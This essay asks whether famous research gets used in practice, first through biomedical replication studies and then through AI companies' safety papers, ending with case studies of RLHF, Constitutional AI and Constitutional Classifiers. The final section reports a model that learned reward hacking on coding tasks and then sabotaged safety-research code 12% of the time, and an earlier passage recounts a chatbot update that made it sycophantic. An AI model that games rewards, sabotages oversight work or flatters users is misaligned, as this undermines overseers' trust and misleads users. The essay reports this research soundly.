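*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a finding that many researchers tried to reproduce. In 1994, a study of a few hundred people, featured on the cover of *Nature*, claimed that variants of the vitamin D receptor gene explained 75% of the genetic variation in bone density. Three years later, the researchers admitted a laboratory error and reported a weaker link. Other researchers tried to replicate the result in more than 100 studies, most of them small, and the original paper was cited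 over 1,000 times. Eventually, a study about 100 times as large as the original found no link between the variants and bone density or fractures.

Cases like this could help explain why Gittelman and Kogut found so few later citations to patents that drew on famous papers. If companies rushed to patent uses of a striking result and then learned that it was wrong, inventors would have had little reason to build on those patents. This explanation is more plausible if famous findings often turn out to be wrong.

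### What drug companies found

For about ten years, scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm published findings from preclinical cancer research (work in cells and animals that precedes trials in patients) before starting projects based on them. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) reports the results for 53 papers that it describes as landmarks. Amgen's scientists confirmed the findings of 6 of them, or 11%.

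The company had deliberately chosen papers that described something completely new, so its scientists expected some failures. When they couldn't reproduce a published result, they tried to contact the authors, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' laboratory.

However, they also tested the findings in additional cell or animal models, and counted a finding as "non-reproduced" if it wasn't robust enough to drive a drug programme. Some of the 47 non-reproduced findings may therefore be true of the cells or mice in the original experiment but not of others. This standard is stricter than what scientists usually mean by replication, but sensible for a company deciding whether to invest.

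Begley and Ellis also compared how often other papers had cited the two groups.

| Journal's impact factor | Number of papers | Average citations if not confirmed | Average citations if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 | 21 | 248 (range 3 to 800) | 231 (range 82 to 519) |
| 5 to 19 | 32 | 169 (range 6 to 1,909) | 13 (range 3 to 24) |

In the most prestigious journals, confirmed and unconfirmed papers had almost the same average number of citations. In the other journals, unconfirmed papers averaged 169 citations and confirmed papers averaged 13. This gap is weak evidence that scientists prefer to cite unreliable work, because it depends on very few papers. Only six papers were confirmed altogether. At least three of them must have been in the most prestigious journals, where confirmed papers had between 82 and 519 citations, because two papers with those counts would average about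 300, which doesn't match the reported average. The average of 13 therefore comes from two or three papers. The average of 169 would fall to about 108 without one paper that had 1,909 citations.

The table doesn't adjust for the papers' ages either. It gives no evidence that Amgen could have used citations to predict which landmark papers could be reproduced, but it contains too little data to show that the more cited ones were less reproducible.

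The scientists' methods were a better guide to whether a finding could be reproduced. According to Begley and Ellis, the scientists in the confirmed studies had paid close attention to controls and bias, and had described all their data. In the other studies, the people analysing the results often knew which samples had been treated, and they frequently presented the results of only one experiment. Some of these papers had nevertheless started whole fields, in which hundreds of later papers extended the original idea without testing it. Some had also led to clinical trials.

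Scientists at the German drug company Bayer had reported similar problems a year earlier. They surveyed 23 laboratory heads about 67 early projects, 47 of them on cancer. The published data fully matched Bayer's own in only 20 to 25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, inconsistencies delayed the project or, more often, ended it.

Neither a journal's impact factor nor the number of independent groups that had published on the same drug target (the molecule a drug is meant to act on) significantly predicted which findings would hold up. Bayer examined only 67 projects, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Begley and Ellis note that some papers might appear in both companies' results, so the two sets of results may not be fully independent.

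### Replications with public methods

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. Unlike the companies, its organisers named the papers and published their own methods and data. Other experts reviewed each experiment's plan before work began, so nobody could change the analysis after seeing the results. The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

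Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, combined the results. To compare experiments that measured different things, they used a standardised effect size:

*effect size = (average of treated group − average of untreated group) ÷ typical variation within a group*

Among the positive effects that the original papers reported in numbers, the median effect size was 2.96. In the replications it was 0.43, about 85% smaller. If tumours within a group typically vary by 20 cubic millimetres, a drug with the original effect would make them 59 cubic millimetres smaller, while one with the replicated effect would make them 9 cubic millimetres smaller.

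Whether the findings failed to replicate depends on the standard used. Among all the positive effects, 79% of the replications pointed in the same direction as the original, compared with the 50% expected from pure noise. But of the 97 positive effects that Errington and colleagues could test statistically against the original, only 43% were significant in the original direction, compared with about 87% expected if the original estimates had been right. When they counted a replication as successful if it met at least three of five criteria, 40% of the positive effects succeeded.

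Results were worse for animals, where only 3 of 25 positive effects (12%) were significant in the same direction, compared with 39 of 72 (54%) in other experiments, such as those on cells. This is probably because the original effects in animals were smaller. Effects shrank by a similar proportion in both groups, which left the animal effects harder to distinguish from no effect.

Effects can shrink like this even if nobody was dishonest or careless. Suppose ten laboratories test a treatment whose true effect size is 0.5, and because their samples are small, their estimates range from −0.5 to 2. If a leading journal publishes only the 2, a good replication will probably find a much smaller effect, even though the treatment works. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, describe leading journals as accepting papers with large effects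 and consistent results, and rejecting those with small or inconsistent ones. If they are right, the papers that become prominent will tend to report exaggerated effects.

Kane and Kimmelman also estimate how much a company should learn from a highly cited paper. The project completed full replication studies of 17 papers. Five of the studies reproduced important parts of the original paper, and six had mixed results. Counting half of the mixed results as successes gives 8 successes out of 17, or 47%. Their lowest estimate, 16%, counts every paper the project planned to study but didn't finish as a failure. This estimate is very harsh, because the project dropped many of those papers over costs or missing materials.

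To see what these rates imply, they compare the odds that an idea is true before and after a highly cited paper supports it:

*odds after the paper = odds before the paper × likelihood ratio*

If 10% of the ideas that cancer researchers test are true, the odds that an idea is true start at 1 to 9. A success rate of 47% means the odds after publication are 47 to 53, about eight times better. With a success rate of 16%, they are only 1.7 times better. If 30% of the ideas were true to begin with, even a 47% success rate only about doubles the odds. These are illustrations, since nobody knows the true starting percentage. But even the most favourable one leaves a company with roughly an even chance that the finding is real, so it would be wise to repeat the experiment before spending much money.

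### Does esteem go with reliability?

Recent evidence is mixed. *Majority of fruit fly immunity studies can be replicated, huge analysis finds* (O'Grady, 2025) reports on a project that examined claims from 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011. The project found support for about 60% of the claims, and nobody had tried to replicate a significant portion of the rest. Many of the claims that failed to replicate came from prestigious journals.

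That could mean prestigious journals favour surprising claims that are less likely to be true. But scientists probably also try harder to repeat findings from those journals, so they discover more of the errors. Some of the tests also used newer methods than the original experiments. The 60% isn't comparable with Amgen's 11%, because a claim about how flies fight infection can be correct without being useful to a drug company.

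*Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses through evidence maps*, published in 2025, examined citations to the papers in the cancer biology project. The fully replicated studies had more citations from patents and policy documents than those that replicated partly or not at all. This supports the view that reliable science is more useful to inventors, but there were so few papers that a single paper very popular with inventors could produce the difference. The papers were also more than ten years old by then, so inventors had had time to find out which findings worked. Their citations may reflect that experience, which wouldn't help a company judge a new paper.

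### From a promising claim to a licensed treatment

Even a finding that other laboratories can reproduce may not lead to a treatment. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) followed 101 papers published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. Each paper claimed that its findings had novel uses in treating or preventing disease. The table shows how far the findings had got by October 2002.

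| Stage | Findings that reached it |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

Industry involvement in the original paper was the best predictor of testing in people. Findings from papers with an industry author reached human testing about eight times as fast as other findings, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3 to 19).

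Ioannidis (2004) suggests in *Materializing research promises* that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the start, and seldom pick up others' independent findings. This fits the third position, that people and organisations decide the outcome. But companies may choose to join the academic projects that are already closest to a product. In that case, the findings would have been developed faster even without a company scientist among the authors.

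Reaching a trial isn't a reliable sign that a finding was good, either. In his 2006 essay, Ioannidis describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that didn't. Researchers must have chosen which ones to test in people for reasons other than the strength of the animal results.

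### How much the failures prove

The Amgen and Bayer reports have over 4,000 citations between them, as Kane and Kimmelman point out, but neither formally defined reproducibility, identified the experiments or explained how the company had repeated them. Other scientists therefore can't check the results, including Amgen's 11%, so there is little reason to trust the reports much more than the papers they criticise. The public project is better evidence. Its results are less dramatic than Amgen's, but still well short of what one would expect from the original papers.

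Some replications may also have failed because the replicators lacked the original team's technique and tacit knowledge. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only 4 of the 193 planned experiments, and that about a third of the original authors were no help or didn't reply.

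However, replications did not consistently succeed more often when the original authors had shared materials or explained their methods well. Amgen also had the original authors direct some of its repeat experiments. The replicators' lack of technique therefore probably explains only some of the failures. In any case, a company will find it hard to develop a product from a finding that only its discoverers can reproduce, unless it can hire one of them or work closely with them.

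The low number of licensed treatments is weaker evidence against highly cited research, because most drugs fail wherever the idea came from. Kane and Kimmelman cite an estimate that as many as 19 out of 20 cancer drugs that enter clinical development are never licensed. Five licences from 101 findings is about the same success rate, even though most of those findings were much further from a licence than a drug that is ready for trials. Some failures also teach researchers that their theory of the disease was wrong, as when a well-run trial shows that a drug hits its target but patients don't improve.

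According to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, when a basic discovery leads to medical use, it takes a median of 24 years to reach the first highly cited human study. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed their papers for only 19 to 23 years. But they found that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later, so a longer follow-up might not have changed their result much.

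The most admired discoveries seem to reach medicine eventually. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* traced the papers behind the Nobel Prizes in Physiology or Medicine from 1995 to 2018. Clinical articles had cited the original papers for every prize-winning discovery except the one on the body's daily rhythm. But a single clinical citation is weak evidence of medical use. The Nobel committee also often waits decades before it chooses, by which time the findings that didn't hold up are no longer candidates, while a company has to choose much earlier.

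### A fair test

Amgen checked landmark papers, the public project checked high-impact papers, and Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed papers in leading journals. None included a comparison group of little-known papers, so these studies don't show whether famous papers are more reliable. If Amgen had also tried to confirm 53 obscure papers and succeeded with only two, its 11% success rate with landmark papers would be a reason to rely on famous ones.

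A fair test would compare highly cited and less cited papers about the same drug targets, because some proteins are much easier to study or to block with a drug than others. Researchers might pick a protein linked to bowel cancer, then choose one paper of each kind from the same year. The two papers should make different claims, since two papers reporting the same result would probably both hold up or both fail. The researchers should count citations over a short fixed period, such as the first three years, so that later successes and failures are less likely to affect which papers count as highly cited.

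The laboratories repeating the experiments shouldn't know which paper is famous. They should first follow the published method exactly, then test the finding in other cells and animals, and report the two results separately. This would distinguish false findings from ones that are true but too narrow for a drug programme. Researchers could then track both groups into clinical trials and record whether a company was involved from the start.

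The main obstacle to comparing famous papers with others is that too few have been tested. If 25% of the famous papers held up and 40% of the others did, a study would need about 150 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The public project covered 23 papers in total.

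## What AI companies publish on safety and how much of it is used

Biomedical researchers can look for patents, trials and licences to learn what became of a famous finding. There are far fewer records of how AI companies' safety papers are used, and each company decides which of its safety research to publish.

### What reviewers and product teams look for

Reviewers for AI conferences mostly ask whether an idea is new, whether it should work on many models, and whether the experiments support the claims. The engineers who run a chatbot, however, need to know how much a safeguard costs per request, how much it delays the answer, how often it refuses harmless requests, and whether they can add it without changing how they train the model.

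These criteria can favour different methods. For example, a chatbot might receive ten million requests a day, 100 of which ask for help with making a weapon. Program A blocks 95 of those 100 but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. Program B blocks 85 and only 0.1% of harmless requests. A paper about A would probably impress reviewers more, because A catches more dangerous requests and a 1% error rate looks small. But A would block about 100,000 harmless requests a day and B about 10,000, so a product team might well choose B, even though it lets through ten more dangerous requests a day.

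Some admired safety papers demonstrate a problem, such as a model's ability to deceive people, without offering a safeguard. Other researchers may find such a result important and cite it often, but a product team can't build it into a product. So the view that science and markets reward different work applies quite easily to AI.

The opposite view, that good papers lead to practical use, has support in AI safety that it lacked in biotechnology. Most of the science behind biotechnology patents came from outside the firms that owned the patents. An AI company often owns the research, the model and the product, so its researchers can test a safeguard on the same model that customers use, without negotiating a licence. Some safety research also improves the product, which gives the company a commercial reason to adopt it.

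However, a company that owns both the research and the product may still not carry an idea from one to the other. The researcher knows which results are fragile, and the product engineer knows how much delay customers will tolerate. On the view that people and organisation decide the outcome, a safeguard reaches the product when one person knows both things or the two work closely together.

### Where the comparison with patents breaks down

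Poege and colleagues could start with patents and trace them back to papers, because patent offices publish every patent they grant. Nobody can do this for safeguards, because a company may keep a safeguard secret for commercial reasons or because a description would help people get around it. Researchers therefore have to start with papers and look for safeguards that came from them, so they miss every safeguard that no paper describes.

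Companies don't sell safeguards separately, so they can see how much computing time a safeguard uses and how many customers it annoys, but they have no similar figure for its value. This probably makes them too quick to drop safeguards with visible drawbacks.

The largest problem is that the worst harms are rare. Suppose a certain kind of disaster would happen once every five years on average, and a safeguard halves the risk. The chance of going five years without a disaster is about 37% (*e*⁻¹) without the safeguard and about 61% (*e*⁻⁰·⁵) with it. Five years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the safeguard works, because that outcome is only about 1.6 times as likely with a working safeguard as with a useless one, and the company will have replaced the model several times by then.

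Harms that happen every day, such as abusive messages, are easier to count. But only the company has the records of what users asked and how the model replied, so outsiders can seldom check its figures.

### What companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collects the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts the 80 it found by main subject. It also considers how each kind of research might benefit a company, through its reputation, its dealings with regulators, or a more useful product.

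| Subject | Papers | What the company might gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Training models on human feedback | 31 | More helpful chatbots and fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Help with hiring, and perhaps better models later |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Customers can use models where mistakes are costly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Evidence of safety for customers and regulators |
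| Power-seeking by models | 3 | Some methods could make products less capable |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable answers |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Little benefit to current products |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Fewer leaks of personal data, easier compliance with privacy law |
| Models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Possible bad publicity and legal liability |

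The search found no papers mainly about risks from AI systems interacting with one another, or about controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust. DeepMind had done relevant work on interactions between AI systems, but it fell outside the search.

The largest group of papers supports the view that good research gets used in practice. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more helpful, so companies had two reasons to use it. Even within this group, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that were nearly ready over those that needed years more research, however promising.

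Interpretability is harder to explain this way, because customers are unlikely to notice it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive interpretability work helps a company hire researchers, which resembles Stern's finding that scientists will accept less pay to be able to publish. But Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers counted in that passage (the total is 19 elsewhere). The number of papers may therefore reflect one company's history and values more than any incentive that AI companies share.

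Companies have a legal reason to avoid studying models built to misbehave. A company that has shown how its own product could be unsafe may find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident. Its lawyers may therefore see less value in this research than scientists do.

Delaney and colleagues made informed guesses about these incentives and didn't test those guesses against what companies actually used. The counts are also more than two years old, and one or two new papers would change the totals for the smaller groups a lot.

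Strauss, Moure and colleagues cover more companies and a longer period in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), written at five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of an AI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

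Safety papers make up about 12% or 14% of the collection, depending on whether the published table counts them twice. The table lists 8,261 papers as "all generative AI", and adding the 1,178 safety papers gives exactly the total of 9,439. If the 8,261 already includes the safety papers, the total counts them twice and the higher share is correct.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI papers, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities averaged 22. In these figures, each institution gets credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

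A single paper can greatly change such totals. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, and including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters. As with the small biotechnology firms, much of a company's standing among researchers may come from one or two papers.

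### Before and after release

Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' safety research concentrates on work done before a model's release, especially alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends) and testing. They used two AI models to sort the testing papers and estimated that only 15 to 35% dealt substantively with what happens after release. This share was about the same for companies and universities. The models left many papers unclassified, so even this wide range is uncertain.

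Research on the period before a model's release may still be used, though. Safety measures used in training and testing also count as deployed safety practices, and alignment training affects every answer the model later gives. A company that publishes only on alignment and testing could be using all of its research or none of it.

Strauss and colleagues also report that only 4% of the companies' papers covered high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The 4% is 67 of the companies' 1,527 generative AI papers, after adjusting for authorship. Most of the 1,527 have nothing to do with safety. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary of the same research, wrongly treats them all as safety papers when it puts 96% of corporate "safety" outputs in the period before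 release.

The 4% is also a rough measure because it comes from a keyword search of titles and abstracts. The search counts a laboratory experiment on "persuasive" models as high-stakes, but it could miss a study of people who ask a chatbot about their debts if the abstract doesn't mention finance. Many of the papers it found weren't about safety, and in the medical group only 26% were.

Only four papers in the whole database address moderation and filtering, even though Strauss and colleagues describe content moderation as widely deployed. The number is low partly because they left out system cards, where a company would normally describe its filters. Still, it suggests that some of the safeguards companies use most may seldom appear in papers, just as some published ideas go unused.

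### Papers that reach patents and public code

Two large studies have tracked references to computing papers in patents and in software repositories, which are public collections of code, usually on the website GitHub. *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (2025) covers about 200,000 papers from 1980 to 2022. On average, 7.1% of them were referenced in patents and 11.6% in repositories.

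*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) used similar data to study 1,747 papers on responsible AI from 2015 to 2022. These papers are about fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability. Their subjects overlap only partly with those of the companies' safety papers, which are more about models that have dangerous abilities or don't do what their developers intend.

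The next table gives the results for AI papers in the larger study and for all five responsible-AI subjects combined. The last column is calculated from the other two. For example, if 4% of papers have 29% of the citations, those papers average about ten times as many citations as the rest.

| Papers | Share of papers | Share of citations | Average citations, relative to the other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
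| AI papers that reached patents | 4% | 29% | 10 times |
| AI papers that reached repositories | 18% | 42% | 3 times |
| Responsible-AI papers that reached patents | 6% | 37% | 10 times |
| Responsible-AI papers that reached repositories | 49% | 70% | 2 times |

Papers cited in patents get many more citations from other papers than those that aren't, as in the rest of science. But older papers have had more time to collect both kinds of citation, which makes the link look stronger than it is. The two studies also share a researcher and much of their method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate teams had got the same result.

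The link is much weaker for code repositories, and a repository may not show that anyone else has taken up the idea. Septiandri and colleagues found that the median paper with any code was linked to a single repository, which in many cases is presumably the one its own researchers released with it.

The 49% is probably too high as well. Septiandri and colleagues collected papers from leading conferences, then added nearly 58,000 more because they had public code. They report that responsible-AI papers reach patents or repositories less often than papers on computer vision (16.9%) or language processing (18.7%). If their table is correct, this can't be true of repositories, because the table puts about half of the responsible-AI papers in a repository.

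The study also excluded papers with fewer citations than years since publication. This removed most of the obscure work, so the study can't show how often companies use papers that hardly any researchers have noticed.

One result in the larger study somewhat supports the view that researchers and inventors want different things. Papers that combined familiar sources were more likely to reach patents, while papers with unusual combinations were more likely to reach repositories. Ke found that patents were more likely to cite novel biomedical papers, but he measured novelty by subject terms, not sources. The difference may also arise because unusual ideas could take longer to reach patents.

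Patents are in any case too slow a measure for this question. Responsible-AI papers typically took more than eight years to reach a patent, and in the larger study the delay for computing papers was 10 to 15 years. At that pace, most of the 2022 safety papers that ever reach a patent will do so in 2030 or later, when the models they studied will be long out of use.

### Use inside the company that published the paper

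Neither study shows whether a company uses its own safety research. Septiandri and colleagues list 31 responsible-AI papers by Google, of which 4 are cited in patents and 11 are linked to code repositories. The patents may belong to other companies, and a patent owner doesn't have to use its invention. Google's researchers may have posted the code for other researchers to try. The study also doesn't record why a patent cites a paper, so some citations may be only for background.

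These measures can even give the wrong result. For example, the company that invented the program for blocking weapon requests might leave it out of its own chatbot because it refuses too many harmless requests. The paper would still count as a success on both measures if a rival cited it in a patent on a variation and students copied the code. If the company instead ran a secret version on every request and published nothing, the program wouldn't appear in the data at all.

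Direct evidence from inside a company is rare, but OpenAI provided some in 2025. Users had complained that an update made its chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. In its account of what went wrong, which the AI Disclosures Project quotes, OpenAI wrote that it was researching related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this research hadn't "yet become part of the deployment process". OpenAI also had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

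So a company can own both the research and the product and still fail to apply the research in time. This is only one case, and the research may have been unfinished. But the failure is what one would expect if people and organisation matter most, because the company had people working on the problem who weren't yet part of the release process.

A broader test could match names, as Gittelman and Kogut did to find patent-publishers. Where an AI company lists the people who worked on a model's safeguards, researchers could compare that list with the names on its safety papers. If doing both jobs helps people get their ideas into products, their ideas should reach products more often than equally cited ideas from colleagues who only do research. The same pattern might also appear because companies assign people to product teams after they write useful papers, so anyone running the test would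 need to check which came first.

### Safety work that stays unpublished

All of these counts leave out research that a company never publishes. In *Our approach to alignment research*, an earlier statement of its plans, OpenAI committed to sharing its alignment research when it was safe to do so, because it wanted every developer of advanced AI to use the best techniques available. *Hello World*, which introduces a blog for OpenAI's alignment researchers, says the blog will include work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", such as ideas that are too early or too narrow for a full paper. The blog should make more of this research public, but its purpose also shows that OpenAI's papers are an incomplete record of its safety work.

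People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much of its safety research stays private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post from 2025, collects several of their accounts. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work isn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it publishes most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but noted that his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, another former employee, described pushback against publishing research that draws attention to such risks.

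French-Owen and Gao may both be right, because they were talking about different work. According to French-Owen, most of the safety staff he saw worked on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and users seeking help with biological weapons. If this work goes mostly into products, while most of the published papers come from more theoretical research, the company's publications would give a poor picture of its safeguards. That would fit the shortage of papers on moderation and filtering. But a handful of personal accounts isn't enough to show that this is what happens, particularly when the post that collects them describes itself as speculative in places.

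In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The reported changes included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing.

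The rules weren't specifically about safety, but Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that, according to researchers, the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Safety tests often produce these kinds of results. Strauss and colleagues also found a steep fall in DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, though they point out that DeepMind was changing from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Google's Gemini models at the time. Researchers who are busy with a product write fewer papers even when they are free to publish.

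Anthropic seems to restrict its safety researchers less. According to the forum post, a prominent staff member, when asked in late 2023, described a policy of publishing safety research, though not all of it, even when this hurt the company commercially. More recently, another senior researcher said that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weigh the value of a paper against the effort of writing it. Both accounts come from Anthropic employees, whom the post doesn't name.

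Limits on publishing may also drive away people who could turn research into products. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks where researchers and engineers work. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's tighter publishing rules may have contributed, which would fit the evidence that some scientists want much higher pay to give up publishing.

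The rules are unlikely to be the main cause. Staff told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals, shares in companies that were about to go public, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. The figures also cover all research and advanced engineering staff, so they don't show whether safety researchers were more likely to leave than others.

### How the missing papers could mislead

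Many of the reasons *On closed-door AI safety research* lists for not publishing are ordinary. Writing a good paper takes time, and much safety work is careful engineering with nothing new enough for a conference. Some results would help people attack a model or help competitors build more capable ones. A company that withholds research for these reasons will tend to leave safeguards it uses unpublished, so its published papers will look less useful than its safety research as a whole.

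Other reasons for withholding research have the opposite effect, making a company's papers look more useful than its research as a whole. If a company discovers a good safeguard that would be too expensive to run, publishing it may lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. A former OpenAI policy researcher quoted in the post also found it much harder to publish research that described a problem without a solution. A company that withholds these projects will mostly publish research it already uses.

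A company's choice of which projects to publish can greatly change how much of its safety research appears to be used. Suppose a company finishes 100 safety projects and uses 40 of them. If it publishes 10 of the projects it uses and 40 of those it doesn't, 20% of its papers describe something in use. If it publishes 30 of the projects it uses and 20 of those it doesn't, the figure is 60%. An outsider who could see only the papers couldn't tell that the true rate is 40% in both cases.

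Unpublished research can still reach other companies. One former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally between researchers. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in advanced AI. It isn't clear from the public description whether they also agreed to share methods for dealing with them. Self-driving car companies, which have also had to decide whether to share safety information, mostly keep their crash data to themselves. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people who worked in that industry regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

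The forum post suggests letting outside auditors see a company's unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor could also group all the company's safety projects by whether they were published and whether they were used, and count the projects in each group. Comparing citation counts for the published projects would then show whether the company is more likely to use its highly cited research than the rest. The company could release these totals without revealing how any of its safeguards work.

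## Safety papers followed into deployed AI systems

Outsiders can trace individual papers through the documents an AI company publishes with each model, though they can't count the company's safety projects. The scale below measures how far a paper's idea has progressed toward use in a deployed system.

| Step | What the documents have to show |
|---|---|
| No documented use | Nothing beyond the research itself |
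| Testing | The company used the method to examine a model before release |
| Training or product | The company trained a released model with it, or runs it in the product |
| Release decision | The company released, restricted or held back a model because of it |

Each idea gets the highest step that the evidence supports. Few reach the release-decision step, because that requires the company to reveal what it would have done without the safeguard or test. Any measure of academic esteem also needs a cutoff date. If a successful product makes a paper famous, the citations that follow are a result of the paper's use and can't explain it.

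### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train a program on goals that nobody could write down as a formula, such as a good backflip. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices:

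*chance that the person prefers clip A = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))*

If A scores two points more than B, the predicted chance is about 88%. The robot then practised to raise its score. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, accepted the paper that year. OpenAI took more than four years to bring the method to customers. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a small language model trained this way to answers from the ordinary GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. It made such models the default for paying software developers, and trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year.

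Christiano and Leike co-wrote both "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) and "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022), so the same people carried the idea from research into a deployed system, like the biotechnology researchers who both publish and patent. Much of the 2017 paper's fame probably came after ChatGPT, so its current citation count is poor evidence that OpenAI used the method because the paper was highly regarded.

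Human comparisons are now one part of a longer process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released that September, describes alignment work at every stage from the choice of training text to the grading of the model's answers.

### Constitutional AI and Constitutional Classifiers

Paying people to compare harmful answers is slow, and the work can be unpleasant. In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *Constitutional AI* that the model do most of this judging itself. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, which replaced human comparisons of harmfulness. People still judged which answers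 were more helpful.

The paper came out as a company preprint, without peer review, and had more than a thousand citations by the end of 2024. Anthropic has used the method to train its Claude models since their release in 2023. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes scores for how well the model follows the constitution. However, Anthropic's current training may share little with the 2022 procedure apart from the name.

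Constitutional Classifiers, a different safeguard with a similar name, are separate models that screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described them in a preprint in January 2025. Their constitution is a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model writes thousands of example conversations on both, and the classifiers learn from these to tell the two kinds of subject apart.

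An early prototype blocked too many harmless requests and needed too much computing. In the researchers' tests, an improved version cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or about 38,000 requests a day for a chatbot that receives ten million. A year later, Anthropic reported a design that needed less computing and refused only 0.05% of real traffic, or about 5,000 requests a day at the same volume.

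Anthropic began running classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It now sells one model in two forms, Claude Fable for general use and Claude Mythos for approved organisations only. Fable has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic released the next version in November, it wrote that Fable's safeguards allow "us to make it available to all users", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

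If the company's own explanation is accurate, the safeguards affected a release decision by changing who could use the model. The safeguards of late 2026 probably derive from the 2025 paper, though this is an inference.

Anthropic has also accepted some drawbacks that might put off a product team. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin in the cybersecurity classifiers while the company works to reduce how many harmless requests they block.

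### Inoculation prompting

A model learning to write code gets a reward when its program passes tests. Sometimes the model finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents about such hacks, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. Once the model learned to cheat on these tasks, it also started to misbehave in unrelated ways. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

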